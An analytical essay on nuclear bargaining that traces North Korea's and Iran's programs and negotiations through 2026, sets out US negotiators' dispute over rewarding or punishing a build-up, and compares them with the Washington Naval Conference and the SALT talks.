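Ash Carter and Perry, who had both worked on the 1994 crisis at the Pentagon, warned that North Korea could extract enough plutonium for about five bombs within weeks and then hide it anywhere. In January 2004, officials at Yongbyon let Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, hold a glass jar of the extracted plutonium.

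Estimates of what North Korea had before the collapse differ. The Congressional Research Service (November 2002) reported that U.S. intelligence agencies believed it had probably built at least one bomb. According to a Berggruen Institute essay, it had no bombs, less than a few kilograms of plutonium and a fledgling centrifuge program. If the essay is right, North Korea got the material for its first bombs because of a dispute over a plant that was years from working. In *Hinge Points*, Hecker and Serbin treat the American decision to abandon the agreement as the first of several bad decisions Washington made because it had not weighed the technical risks. Responsible Statecraft's review of the book (2023) reports that Hecker considers it the most damaging of them.

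### Two agreements and a nuclear test

North Korea next negotiated with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea together. In August 2005 its vice foreign minister, Kim Gye Gwan, told Hecker's group that there would be no deal without a light-water reactor, which the 1994 agreement had promised. At the time, technicians at Yongbyon were extracting plutonium from a second load of fuel.

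In September the six governments signed a joint statement. North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programs, and the others promised energy aid and a discussion of the reactor "at an appropriate time". The United States then issued its own statement, which withdrew part of what it had signed. The US Treasury had also acted against a bank in Macau, and the bank froze about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea stopped negotiating seriously and in October 2006 tested a bomb. The yield was well below the 4 kilotons North Korea had announced as its target.

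Four months after the test, North Korea had a better offer. Under the February 2007 agreement, it would receive up to a million tons of oil or equivalent aid for shutting down and disabling Yongbyon, and the United States would begin taking North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Washington also arranged the return of the frozen $25 million. This is the clearest case in the North Korean record of a build-up followed by better terms, and Hecker and Serbin describe the Bush administration as eager to engage after the test. But several opponents of a deal had also left the administration, and the war in Iraq was going badly, so the test may not have been the only reason for the change.

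North Korea removed equipment from the site and blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras. Hecker inspected the work in 2007 and 2008 and judged the steps serious but reversible in less than a year. About three quarters of the aid arrived. The agreement broke down at the end of 2008 over how to check North Korea's declaration of its past plutonium production. In April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors, who have not returned, and in May it tested a second bomb. Robert Gates, the American defense secretary, said he was tired of buying the same horse twice.

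### The centrifuge hall and the offer in Hanoi

In November 2010 North Korean officials took Hecker into a hall at Yongbyon that contained about 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades. They said the plant made reactor fuel and had a capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year, which would be enough to enrich uranium for one bomb every seven or eight months. The plant supported at least part of the American accusation of 2002, because North Korea could hardly have built something so modern from nothing in the 18 months since it expelled the inspectors.

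Hecker advised Washington to settle for no more bombs, no better bombs and no exports. In February 2012 the two governments announced a more modest deal. North Korea would stop enrichment at Yongbyon, suspend nuclear and long-range missile tests and let inspectors return, and the United States would send 240,000 tons of food. Six weeks later North Korea tried to launch a satellite. It regarded space launches as outside the deal, but the Obama administration had not agreed to that exception and walked away. Hecker and Serbin think the United States lost more than it gained by walking away, since the failed launch taught North Korea little and inspectors would have regained access to the centrifuges. Over the next couple of years North Korea doubled the size of the centrifuge hall. In January 2015 it offered to suspend nuclear tests if the United States suspended its military exercises with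 South Korea, and Washington refused within a day.

In September 2017 North Korea tested what was probably a hydrogen bomb. Hecker and Serbin put the yield at 200 to 250 kilotons, about fifteen times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A missile test in November showed that its missiles could reach the whole United States. Kim Jong Un then indicated that his nuclear force was complete and turned to diplomacy. He met President Trump in Singapore in June 2018 and in Hanoi in February 2019.

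In Hanoi Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon in exchange for relief from five sets of UN sanctions, adopted in 2016 and 2017, that had cut off most of North Korea's exports. Trump wanted more than Yongbyon, including enrichment sites elsewhere, and his national security adviser, John Bolton, opposed anything short of complete disarmament. The summit ended early without a deal. The reactor, idle since late 2018, was running again by mid-2021.

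North Korea has called Yongbyon "the heart" of its program, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). In 1994 Yongbyon was nearly the whole program, and freezing it stopped all known production. Closing it in 2019 would still have ended plutonium production, but would have left the existing bombs and at least one enrichment plant, at Kangson near Pyongyang. By expanding elsewhere, North Korea had reduced the value of the site it was trying to trade, and keeping the other plants secret also made its offer less convincing.

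The offers generally got smaller as the program grew. North Korea got by far its best terms in 1994, when it had one small reactor and no tested bomb. The 2007 agreement offered at most the equivalent of two years of the earlier oil deliveries, and by 2019 North Korea could not get a deal at all. This pattern supports Volpe, who expects states to bargain best soon after they become able to make fissile material, more than it supports Bas and Coe, who expect late deals to be more generous. It is weak evidence, though, because the rounds of talks were not independent. Each collapse made the next American government less willing to make concessions, and North Korea asked for much more in Hanoi than it had in 2012.

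### From capacity to an arsenal

Closing the old reactor would achieve even less now that North Korea is expanding its uranium enrichment. In August 2026 the IAEA reported a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades. Analysts identified it by comparing satellite images with photographs of Kim's June visit, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026). An annex at Kangson apparently began operating in January, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*. Builders started another extension at Yongbyon in mid-September and had finished the exterior by late October. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) also names a third enrichment site, at Kusong.

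VERTIC, a research group in London, estimates that the plants at Yongbyon and Kangson can now do about 90,900 units of separative work a year, eleven times what Hecker's hosts claimed in 2010, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). By VERTIC's figures, that would yield about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for 13 bombs by the IAEA's measure. VERTIC had to assume how well the centrifuges work, and the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said in April that such increases are hard to calculate without a visit (Euronews, 2026). The old reactor now adds little to this. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) considers 4 to 6 kilograms of plutonium a reasonable estimate for its latest batch of fuel.

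The Federation of American Scientists estimated in March 2026 that North Korea had about 60 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. The country's leaders say the warheads are not for trade. In June Kim Jong Un's sister, Kim Yo Jong, called the country's nuclear status "absolutely non-negotiable", according to Geo News' *North Korea nuclear programme 'absolutely non-negotiable'* (2026). In late November Kim Jong Un toured two plants, one new and one being expanded, and called the arsenal's growth irreversible. Days earlier he had ignored Trump's offer to meet during a trip to China, according to Newsday's *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026).

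North Korea was once willing to trade a freeze of its reactor, but its warheads are harder to trade away. Freezing the reactor meant giving up some electricity and about one bomb a year, and North Korea could restart it if the other side broke its word. The warheads protect the government from attack, and it would lose that protection once it handed them over, while the other side could reimpose sanctions later. North Korean officials have pointed to Libya, which gave up its weapons program in 2003 and whose leader, Muammar Gaddafi, fell in 2011 to rebels with NATO air support. A deal over warheads would also be harder to verify. Satellites can show whether a reactor is running, but no one outside North Korea knows how many warheads it has or where they are, so even if it surrendered them all, other countries would struggle to confirm it.

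There was probably no single moment when the weapons stopped being negotiable. North Korea promised to give them up in 2005 and again in 2007, after its first test, and as late as 2018 Kim signed a commitment to work toward "complete denuclearization" of the peninsula. Each time, however, it mostly offered its means of making more weapons, and it never proposed a date and terms for giving up existing warheads.

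That kind of bargain may still be possible. Moon Seong Mook, a South Korean analyst quoted in Newsday, interprets Kim's factory tour as a message to Trump to drop his demand for denuclearization if he wants a meeting. Kim had said much the same in September 2025. Feng (2026), in *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for failure*, expects Kim to ask for recognition as a nuclear power and then for an end to UN sanctions, although Kim said in November that he would never seek anyone's recognition.

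In August, the State Department still insisted on complete denuclearization (The Korea Times, *State Dept. reaffirms US commitment to 'complete' denuclearization of N. Korea*, 2026). Anthony Ruggiero, a former American official, thinks Trump might nevertheless tacitly accept the arsenal, and wants any deal to include verifiable limits on long-range missiles (The Korea Times, *Trump could discuss 'tacit' NK nuke acceptance with Kim in possible summit*, 2026). The South Korean scholar Moon Chung-in said in an interview that he would start with a suspension, move to reductions, and leave elimination for later (Bahk, *Denuclearization can no longer be on agenda for US-NK talks*, 2026). In talks that began with a suspension, the new enrichment plants would give Kim leverage, because halting production is a bigger concession when production is fast. Outsiders cannot tell whether he is building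 them for that purpose. No talks were under way at the start of December 2026.

### Three explanations of the same record

One explanation is that North Korea always meant to build the bomb and negotiated to gain time and aid. The evidence for this view includes a reactor well suited to making weapons plutonium, secret work on centrifuges during the freeze, and the reactor that North Korea helped Syria build while negotiating over its own. President Bush argued in 2003 that the United States had honored the 1994 agreement while North Korea was enriching uranium. The freeze is the main evidence against this view, because a government that wanted bombs above all would not readily have let inspectors guard five bombs' worth of plutonium for eight years while two large unfinished reactors decayed. But North Korea went through an economic collapse and a famine in those years and might not have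 been able to finish the reactors anyway.

Another explanation is that North Korea would have traded the program away if Washington had chosen differently. The main evidence is that the United States abandoned or qualified its side of the bargain shortly before the breakdowns of 2002, 2005 and 2012. North Korea's persistence about light-water reactors also suggests that it wanted more than electricity. Its power grid could not have handled two such large plants, but they would have tied the United States and its allies to the country for decades. This view depends on what North Korea would have done under agreements that did not last. Much of the best evidence also comes from Hecker's visits, where he saw what his hosts chose to show him. They wanted to convince Washington that their deterrent was real, and they also had reason to appear willing to make a deal.

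The third possibility is that North Korea pursued weapons and a settlement at the same time. Hecker and Serbin call this a dual-track strategy and date it to the early 1990s, when Kim Il Sung had lost reliable support from Moscow and Beijing. He wanted a lasting relationship with the United States but thought he had to negotiate from strength, and the nuclear program was the only strength he had left. His successors shifted priority between the two tracks. In slides for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022), Hecker argues that what Americans called provocations were mostly planned steps in the weapons program rather than attempts to anger Washington or draw a particular response.

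*Hinge Points* therefore makes two separate claims, that North Korea kept both options open and that better American decisions could have led it to give up the weapons. The first has more support because it accounts for both the long freeze and the secret centrifuges, which are hard to reconcile under the other explanations. Hecker and Serbin also report behavior that does not support the second claim. By their account, North Korea had put weapons ahead of diplomacy by the autumn of 2008, before President Obama took office, and then used a satellite launch to provoke a condemnation that would justify its second test.

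The claim that North Korea's strategy was to do both is hard to disprove, since it fits almost anything North Korea did. The best test would have been an agreement that both sides kept long enough to reach the final steps. The Agreed Framework came closest, but the reactors were years late and North Korea was working on enrichment.

If North Korea was doing both, it would have built the program anyway, and the oil was partly a bonus.

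### Seoul within range of artillery

In 1994 the Pentagon had a plan to destroy Yongbyon with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. Perry, who had drawn it up, believed the strike would succeed, and he and Carter later wrote that they were highly confident it would not release radioactivity, according to Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea*. Perry decided against the strike because he expected North Korea to retaliate against the South and start a much larger war, he told the Los Angeles Times in *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017).

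North Korea had an army of about a million and hundreds of artillery pieces near the border, within range of Seoul. Pentagon planners estimated that a war could cause up to a million military and civilian casualties, according to the Washington Examiner's *History lesson*. When Clinton asked the American commander in Korea for an estimate, the general answered, "One million killed and one trillion spent," PBS recounts. Carter then announced a possible deal on live television, which made a strike politically harder too.

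In the earlier example of a hidden bomb program, the rival would get 0.10 by living with the bomb. If war had left it with only 0.05, it would not have attacked even if it were certain the program existed. North Korea faced a rival in roughly that position before it had any bombs, so its visible build-up was much safer than the same build-up would have been elsewhere.

Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in September 2007, before it had started up, and Syria did not retaliate. The reactor was of the same general type as the one at Yongbyon, and North Koreans had helped to build it. Iran relied on Hezbollah's rockets to deter attack, much as North Korea relies on the artillery facing Seoul, and was attacked after losing most of that protection. A government without such a deterrent has little reason to expect that it could openly remove the fuel from a reactor and be offered two new ones.

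## Reward, discount or punish: the negotiators' dispute

Officials who dealt with Iran and North Korea still disagree about whether Washington should have offered those reactors, or anything else, in return for capacity built against American wishes. They have argued about it mostly in memoirs, speeches, testimony and interviews. These are the most direct evidence of what negotiators thought they were doing, but nearly all the speakers were defending a deal or a refusal to make one. A statement is more believable when it embarrassed the speaker, or when the speaker did not expect the other side to hear it.

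### What the builders said, and to whom

The most revealing statement by a builder is Hassan Rouhani's speech about finishing the Isfahan plant during the talks with Europe. He gave it to senior officials on Iran's Supreme Cultural Revolution Council, and a Persian journal printed it in September 2005. The Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words* dates the speech to mid-2005, while *Can Rouhani Deliver a Nuclear Deal?* (Tull and Stricker 2013) dates it to around 2004. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Rouhani closed by telling his listeners that it was time to break their fast, and the only Ramadan between the events he mentions and the printing fell in October and November 2004. He was therefore speaking during the negotiations, to colleagues who suspected him of conceding too much.

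He told them that Iran had agreed to suspend work only in areas where it had no technical problems. He also thought that talks would be useful even without a result, because they could delay Iran's referral to the Security Council by a year and give its engineers that time to work.

In a less famous passage of the longer text, *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*, Rouhani (2005) admits that Iran's leaders had already decided what to concede before the European ministers came to Tehran in October 2003. With or without a deal, they would suspend part of the program, report their past nuclear work and accept tougher inspections. They then traded those steps for a European promise to keep the case out of the Security Council.

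Rouhani expected the Europeans to offer reactors, guaranteed fuel and trade in return for a long suspension, but he showed little interest in such a deal. He hoped that once Iran could make its own fuel, the world would see that it "has no choice", as had happened with Pakistan's bomb and Brazil's enrichment. On this view, capacity is useful because it ends the argument over whether a country may have it, and any concessions are secondary.

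Rouhani had reason to present a compromise as a trick. Jenkins (2013), in *Did Hassan Rohani Dupe Europe in 2003?*, describes the Isfahan passage as Rouhani defending his record, though others cite it as proof that he fooled the Europeans. Iran did finish the plant, so the only doubt is how much of this he had planned.

He told voters much the same story when he ran for president in 2013. When he was accused on television of halting the program, he called that "a lie", according to The Express Tribune's *Iran's presidential candidates clash over nuclear approach* (2013). Tull and Stricker quote his claim that Iran had 150 centrifuges when he took over the negotiations and about 1,700 "ready" when he left. Only 164 were installed at Natanz in August 2005, so the larger figure presumably includes machines in storage.

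Tull and Stricker concluded that the West should expect Rouhani to use any new talks to buy time for Iran's nuclear program. This prediction was wrong, because the standstill agreed in November 2013 held until the final deal. It covered much more than the 2003 suspension, which had left out the uranium conversion plant at Isfahan.

In April 2021, as president, Rouhani was addressing Iran's enemies as well as Iranians. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Iran nuclear talks are moving ahead, despite Israeli attack* quotes him calling 60 percent enrichment the answer to those enemies' "evilness" and offering to stop it if others returned to full compliance with the 2015 deal. He presented the step as both revenge and a bargaining offer. IranWire, a news site critical of the government, reported that officials called the enrichment a deterrent that would strengthen their "bargaining power".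 Because it does not name the officials, this is weaker evidence than Rouhani's public offer. Officials also said the uranium was for medical isotopes, having earlier mentioned ship engines. The medical explanation suited a foreign audience, while talk of bargaining power suited a domestic one, but they can't both have been the main reason for a step Iran announced two days after the sabotage at Natanz.

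North Korean officials have mostly spoken to foreigners or through state media, so their statements were usually part of the bargaining. When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, it said its nuclear work would be limited to producing electricity. By June, its news agency said a nuclear deterrent would let the country spend less on conventional forces. Kim Gye Gwan, who had insisted on a light-water reactor in 2005, declared in May 2018 that North Korea would never trade its nuclear program for American economic help. But nine months later, Kim Jong Un offered to give up the Yongbyon nuclear complex in exchange for sanctions relief.

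### Paying for the capacity that exists

The case for rewarding a buildup comes mainly from Americans who negotiated nuclear deals. Robert Gallucci negotiated the Agreed Framework with North Korea, William Burns led the secret talks with Iran in Oman, and Wendy Sherman led the American team that negotiated the 2015 deal with Iran. All three compare a deal with what would probably happen without one. Gallucci could point to the two large reactors that North Korea stopped building in 1994. Burns wrote in his memoir, *The Back Channel*, that a ban on Iranian enrichment might have been possible a decade earlier but was extremely unlikely once Iran had some 19,000 centrifuges. Sherman told senators in early 2014 that she too would have liked zero enrichment but did not expect to get it.

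Iran's 2005 offers are their best evidence. One would have capped the program at a single cascade of 164 centrifuges, far below the roughly 3,000 in Iran's spring proposal. Washington rejected that cap partly because it demanded no enrichment at all, according to the Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment* (2025). By May 2025 Iran had 125 cascades, about two thirds of which used more efficient machines. The editor Mohammad Ali Shabani told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had once "begged" for permission to run a few cascades in a laboratory.

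Iran might not have stayed at 164, however. In the autumn of 2004, its chief negotiator told colleagues that Iran should finish the fuel cycle so that the world would have to accept it. A government with that aim might have signed the cap and treated it as a pause. But the cap would have given inspectors a clear limit to check, and other governments a clear breach to react to if Iran exceeded it.

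The Arms Control Association, which favors limited enrichment, also argues that Iran saw its enrichment plants as insurance against Washington leaving a deal. Washington could restore sanctions quickly, but Iran would need much longer to recover its leverage if it had no centrifuges. Iran could therefore more easily trust a deal that left it some capacity. But the same centrifuges would also help Iran if it wanted to leave the deal.

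These negotiators also had an interest in believing that no better terms were available. Burns and Sherman published their memoirs after Trump left the 2015 deal, when its defenders were under attack. Still, their basic point holds in the worked example, where the rival gets 0.50 by rewarding a completed build-up and only 0.25 without a deal.

### Paying nothing for the addition

Robert Gates objected to rewarding North Korea twice for the same concession, but would not necessarily have objected to rewarding it once. He is usually counted among the hard-liners because he was calling for tougher sanctions when he complained about buying the same horse twice. At a conference in Singapore in May 2009, the Sun Journal reported, he said that North Korea created crises and left others to "pay the price to return to the status quo ante". In the U.S. Army's *Gates*, he repeated the horse line and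 asked for "concrete actions" before negotiations, suggesting a halt to missile tests as one of them, which a government that punished on principle would not have done.

Gates had good grounds for the complaint, since the United States had paid for a freeze at Yongbyon in 1994 and then for disabling the same reactor in 2007. President Obama made a similar point in June 2009, when he promised to break a pattern in which North Korea behaved belligerently and then received food, fuel and loans. Both men were willing to negotiate, but not to give North Korea more because of a recent provocation.

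In the worked example, a discount of this kind would remove the incentive to build. The builder would have received 0.40 without building and can expect 0.50 after building. If the rival refuses to offer more than 0.40, the builder should still accept, because its fallback is only 0.25. After the 0.04 it spent on construction, it is left with 0.36, less than if it had not built. But the discount works only if the rival sticks to its offer, and the rival also loses if the builder holds out. Each side can wait for the other to give in, and the builder can keep building while it waits.

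In Vienna, the Biden administration sought roughly a return to the 2015 terms, which was close to a discount. This position denied Iran a better offer but didn't stop the build-up or produce a deal, partly because Iran doubted that the old terms would last.

Negotiators also find it hard to agree on what was added for the talks. American officials saw the centrifuges installed after 2019 as breaches that Iran should reverse before it earned anything new. Iran saw them as a response to the American withdrawal. In Iran's view, giving them up on the original terms would mean suffering for Washington's breach. In April 2021 the two governments could not agree on which should move first.

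In *Iran's Nuclear Diplomacy*, Singh (2023), who worked on the Middle East in President Bush's National Security Council, makes the strongest case that partial deals reward a buildup. He describes a strategy of "feint and advance", in which Iran accepts a limited deal when pressure is building, the deal treats its latest advances as the new starting point, and Iran then moves beyond it. His main example is the unwritten understanding of 2023. Iran reportedly agreed to dilute some of its 60 percent uranium, accumulate it more slowly and install no more advanced centrifuges at Fordow. In return, the United States reportedly stopped enforcing sanctions on Iranian oil, and by August sales had reached about 2.2 million barrels a day, matching their pre-sanctions high. The 2015 deal had banned outright most of the activity that Iran promised to slow down.

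Singh also thinks that Iran deterred the Europeans and Americans from restoring UN sanctions by threatening to enrich uranium to 90 percent. If so, the build-up won Iran a concession that appears in no agreement. His remedies go beyond a discount and include a crackdown on oil sales, more military pressure and a threat to restore the sanctions. In 2023 he warned that Iran might forget how much riskier it was to cross the nuclear threshold than to stay at it. In 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran, although it had not crossed the threshold.

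### Demanding a halt first

John Bolton, Bush's ambassador to the United Nations and later Trump's national security adviser, rejected the bargain itself. In a 2007 interview cited by the Arms Control Association, he said the choice was between using force and an Iran with nuclear weapons. By then he had left the Bush administration and was criticizing a policy he had failed to stop. His argument is still serious because talks give a builder time, as Rouhani had told his colleagues, and rewarding the builder shows other governments that building works.

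Iran's own account gives some support to the case for pressure. Rouhani said that Iran's leaders felt in danger in 2003, after American forces had occupied Iraq and officials in Washington were turning their attention to Iran. They decided on a suspension in those months, before they had a deal. Fear of the Security Council as well as of an invasion seems to have influenced them more than the European offer did.

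The United States then tried to make suspension a condition for talks. In May 2006 Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, offered to join the Europeans in talks with Iran once it suspended enrichment and reprocessing, and the Security Council soon made the suspension a legal requirement. This differed from demanding a permanent ban, because American officials suggested that Iran could resume enrichment after a moratorium if it resolved the IAEA's questions and showed an economic need for the fuel. The table tracks the demands for a suspension and for a permanent ban.

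| Period | American demand on enrichment | Iran's program |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 to 2005 | Zero in any deal | One cascade, idle |
| 2006 to 2008 | Suspension before talks, with a possible restart later | From one cascade to several thousand centrifuges |
| 2009 to 2012 | Suspension at first, dropped as a condition by 2012 | 8,700 centrifuges by late 2009, then more |
| 2013 to 2015 | Limits | About 19,000 centrifuges, cut to 6,104 |
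| April to June 2025 | Limits at first, then zero | Over 20,000 centrifuges |
| June to October 2026 | A long suspension, then possibly low levels | No known working plant |

The precondition that Iran suspend enrichment was already weakening before Bush left office. In July 2008 he sent Burns to sit in on talks in Geneva while Iran's centrifuges were running. Obama pressed for suspension again but did not make it a condition of the fuel swap he offered in 2009. In 2011 his secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, told Congress that Iran could one day have a right to enrich under strict conditions. By 2012, the Arms Control Association reports, Washington no longer required a suspension before negotiating.

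The precondition did not stop Iran from building, and Iran could put off direct talks with Washington simply by refusing to stop. The precondition did not necessarily cause the growth, since Iran might have built just as fast during talks. But the United States got its first real halt in November 2013, in exchange for sanctions relief, after it had stopped demanding a halt in advance. Iran wanted the relief because the sanctions had hurt, so advocates of pressure can claim part of the credit, though their case for the precondition itself is weaker.

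The demand for zero enrichment returned in the spring of 2025. Steve Witkoff had suggested at the start of the talks that Iran might keep a small, closely monitored enrichment program. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, objected that Iran was the only country without nuclear weapons that enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association points out that Japan, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands all host enrichment, and that Brazil and West Germany once raised proliferation concerns too. A written American proposal in June reportedly allowed some enrichment in Iran until a regional consortium could replace it, but Trump was publicly demanding its complete elimination.

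The association accuses some of Trump's advisers, and some of Bush's before them, of making demands intended to disrupt diplomacy. This is an opponent's guess about their motives, but a demand that the other side is certain to reject disrupts diplomacy whether or not anyone intended it to.

The strikes then stopped Iran's known enrichment in June 2025, which the precondition had not done. A year later the American position had softened again. Trump told The New York Times that Iran could eventually enrich uranium to low levels of no military use, after a restriction of 15 to 20 years (Poladova, 2026, *Iran may continue low-level uranium enrichment, Trump says*).

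In October 2026 Vice President Vance called for a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity. He refused to "trade words for actions", according to The Express Tribune's *Vance says Iran must cut enrichment to end war* (2026). Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether he was dropping the demand for zero enrichment or describing a first step. Vance also said that Iran must not rebuild its destroyed plants, according to Geo News' *US VP Vance says Iran must cut enrichment to end war* (2026). But a promise not to rebuild is mostly words, and after the bombing Iran had few working machines left to switch off in front of inspectors. Its uranium was the main thing it could still physically hand over. By late November the talks had stalled over that stockpile, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations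 stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

### Who could have learned the lesson

Much of the case for punishment depends on other governments watching. In the worked example, the rival gets 0.50 by rewarding a build-up and 0.45 by going to war over it, so war leaves it 0.05 worse off. It would lose 0.10 each time another state copied the build-up, if the stakes were the same. Punishment is worthwhile if it has a better than even chance of deterring one imitator. If there are few possible imitators, or they have other reasons to build, the rival does better by rewarding the build-up.

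Rouhani's account suggests that Iran, the obvious candidate for a state that learned from North Korea's 1994 deal, drew on other examples. He dated Iran's search for fuel technology to the late 1980s and its acceleration to 1999 or 2000, and the examples he gave his colleagues were Pakistan and Brazil. Neither had received reactors in return for stopping. He was impressed that both had finished their programs and that the world had "started to work with them".

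Libya is a closer match. It revived its nuclear program in 1995, a few months after the Agreed Framework, and bought centrifuge equipment on the black market. It gave the program up in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. Yet it had hidden the program for years, which is odd if it meant to trade it away. Syria copied North Korea's reactor with North Korean help. It hid the reactor too, and never offered to trade it before Israel bombed it. These governments may have wanted what North Korea had built, but there is little sign that they were copying its way of bargaining.

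America's partners watched the 2015 deal with Iran. The United Arab Emirates had renounced enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with Washington. In 2015 its ambassador reportedly told an American congressman that the country no longer considered itself bound by that promise, since Iran could now enrich. The UAE has not built an enrichment plant. Saudi Arabia has long resisted making the same promise, and its energy minister said in January 2025 that the kingdom would enrich uranium. It has no known enrichment plant either, and its crown prince has presented a Saudi bomb as a response to an Iranian one, not as a way to win concessions. South Korea obtained American support for civilian enrichment in November 2025, after years of asking. North Korea's growing arsenal is enough to explain South Korea's interest, even if it drew no lesson from Iran.

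There is little evidence that rewarding states for a buildup leads others to start one. Very few governments have started nuclear weapons programs since 1980, which makes a large effect unlikely but also leaves few cases for detecting a small one. Rewarding buildups seems to have had more influence on what other states ask for, because a government that has seen Washington accept Iranian centrifuges can reasonably ask why it should renounce its own.

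The better evidence of learning comes from the states that received the concessions. North Korea returned to negotiations with the same reactor, and Iran, which had won the right to enrich in 2015 after a long build-up, began another build-up when sanctions returned. Gates was complaining about this kind of repeated bargaining, and a discount addresses it more directly than striking one country to deter another.

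Punishment also sets precedents. North Korean officials cite Libya as a reason to keep their weapons. Rouhani drew a different lesson in 2004, telling his colleagues that the "Libyan model" meant more than shipping out centrifuges, because Libya also had to change its policy on Israel and abandon Palestinian groups. Since then, the United States has twice bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapon, while the US president has sought another meeting with Kim Jong Un, who has about 60 nuclear weapons.

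## Evidence from other limits: warships, missiles, fishing and gases

Nobody knows how much Iran or North Korea would have built if neither had expected to negotiate. Limits on warships, missiles, fishing and refrigerant gases show more clearly how people act when they expect a limit. Several had a clear reference date, the date whose holdings determine each party's limit. For fishing and gases, there are also figures from before and after people learned of the limit.

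### Battleships at Washington

In the summer of 1921 the United States invited Britain, Japan, France and Italy to discuss naval limits. The invited countries knew about the talks a few months ahead but did not know the American terms. When the talks opened on 12 November, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes named the ships he wanted the American, British and Japanese navies to scrap. The Spectator (1921) counted 66 capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) on his list. Under his proposal, Britain would keep 22, the United States 18 and Japan 10, and none of them would build another for ten years.

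The plan, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes 1921), measured each navy by its existing strength, including the work already done on unfinished ships. A half-built ship counted as half a ship of its size, the Australian Press Association reported. The United States had spent more than $330 million on 15 new capital ships that were still under construction. Hughes offered to scrap all 15, but they still counted in the sum that gave Japan 60 percent of the American tonnage, so they improved the American terms. Britain gave up four large ships that it had authorized but not begun, according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020). Under this rule, those ships would not have improved Britain's terms.

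Japan asked for a higher ratio because of its geography. Hughes responded in a telegram to his ambassador in Tokyo, which the State Department published as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. He wrote that the only alternatives were competition or "stopping where we are", and that by his count the true ratio was nearer 10 to 5 than 10 to 6. He argued that a ratio based on what each country said it needed would restart the race. This is probably the best argument for stock-based allocation, which sets each party's limit in proportion to what it already holds, though it came from the government whose recent building the method rewarded most.

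The main dispute over dates concerned one Japanese battleship, the Mutsu. Hughes listed it for scrapping as a ship that had been launched but not finished. Japanese newspapers answered that the navy had already commissioned it, which put it in the same position as the one new American battleship that Hughes had spared. Japan had commissioned the Mutsu on 24 October, 19 days before the speech. The yard may have hurried the last weeks of work, but the ship had been under construction since 1918, so Japan can't have started it for the conference. Public collections had helped pay for the ship, and Admiral Kato, the chief Japanese delegate, pleaded to keep it, citing strong feeling at home.

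Japan kept the Mutsu and scrapped an older ship instead. *Disarmament*, by the Australian and N.Z. Cable Association, reports that Arthur Balfour agreed for Britain on condition that the ratio stayed the same. To preserve it, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones, while both scrapped older ships. The final limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, up from 500,000 and 300,000 in the original plan. Keeping one nearly finished ship therefore raised all three limits by 5 percent without changing Japan's share, and left the three navies with seven battleships carrying 16-inch guns instead of two.

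There was no general rush to build before the conference. A battleship took about three years to build, so a few months' notice was useful only for a ship that was almost ready. Governments also had little reason to expect a real limit. Hughes reminded the delegates that the peace conferences at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 had produced only resolutions in favor of further study. For cruisers and other smaller warships, he proposed that navies could finish any whose keels they had laid by 11 November, the day before he spoke, so it was already too late to lay more in response.

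The final treaty left out that part of the plan. It limited the size of individual cruisers but not their number, and the navies then competed to build cruisers of the largest permitted size. The same three governments met in Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers but failed to reach an agreement.

### Bargaining chips in the missile talks

American officials in the Cold War spoke openly of using weapons as bargaining chips. The practice was familiar enough by 1977 that the political scientists Robert Bresler and Robert Gray published an article titled *The Bargaining Chip and SALT*. SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, began in 1969.

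The best-known bargaining chip in those talks was Safeguard, a system of interceptors against incoming missiles. But when President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger proposed it in early 1969, they wanted a working defense against accidental or small launches, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. Congress was reluctant to pay for it. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from May of that year, says that the full system could not have passed "under any circumstances" and that a version with four sites tended to win support only as a bargaining chip.

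Even so, Safeguard seems to have helped the United States in the negotiations. In January 1971 Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador that Washington would accept an agreement on missile defenses if the Soviet Union kept working on limits for offensive weapons, with no new starts on intercontinental missiles in the meantime. University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* describes this as an attempt to break a deadlock. In May 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that allowed each only two missile-defense sites, along with a five-year freeze on missile launchers. This was a good bargain for the United States, which had traded away a system it was unlikely to build. It finished one site in 1975 and decided to close it almost as soon as it was working.

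*The Decade of Détente*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that the freeze applied to launchers already deployed or under construction. The Soviet Union had added several hundred land-based missiles during the talks, while the American number had not changed since 1967. The freeze therefore allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. The Soviet program is poor evidence that Moscow built for leverage, because it was well under way before the talks began. Still, a freeze on existing numbers favors whoever is still building. This freeze was also looser than Hughes's rule for cruisers, because it prohibited new land-based launchers only from 1 July 1972, five weeks after the signing.

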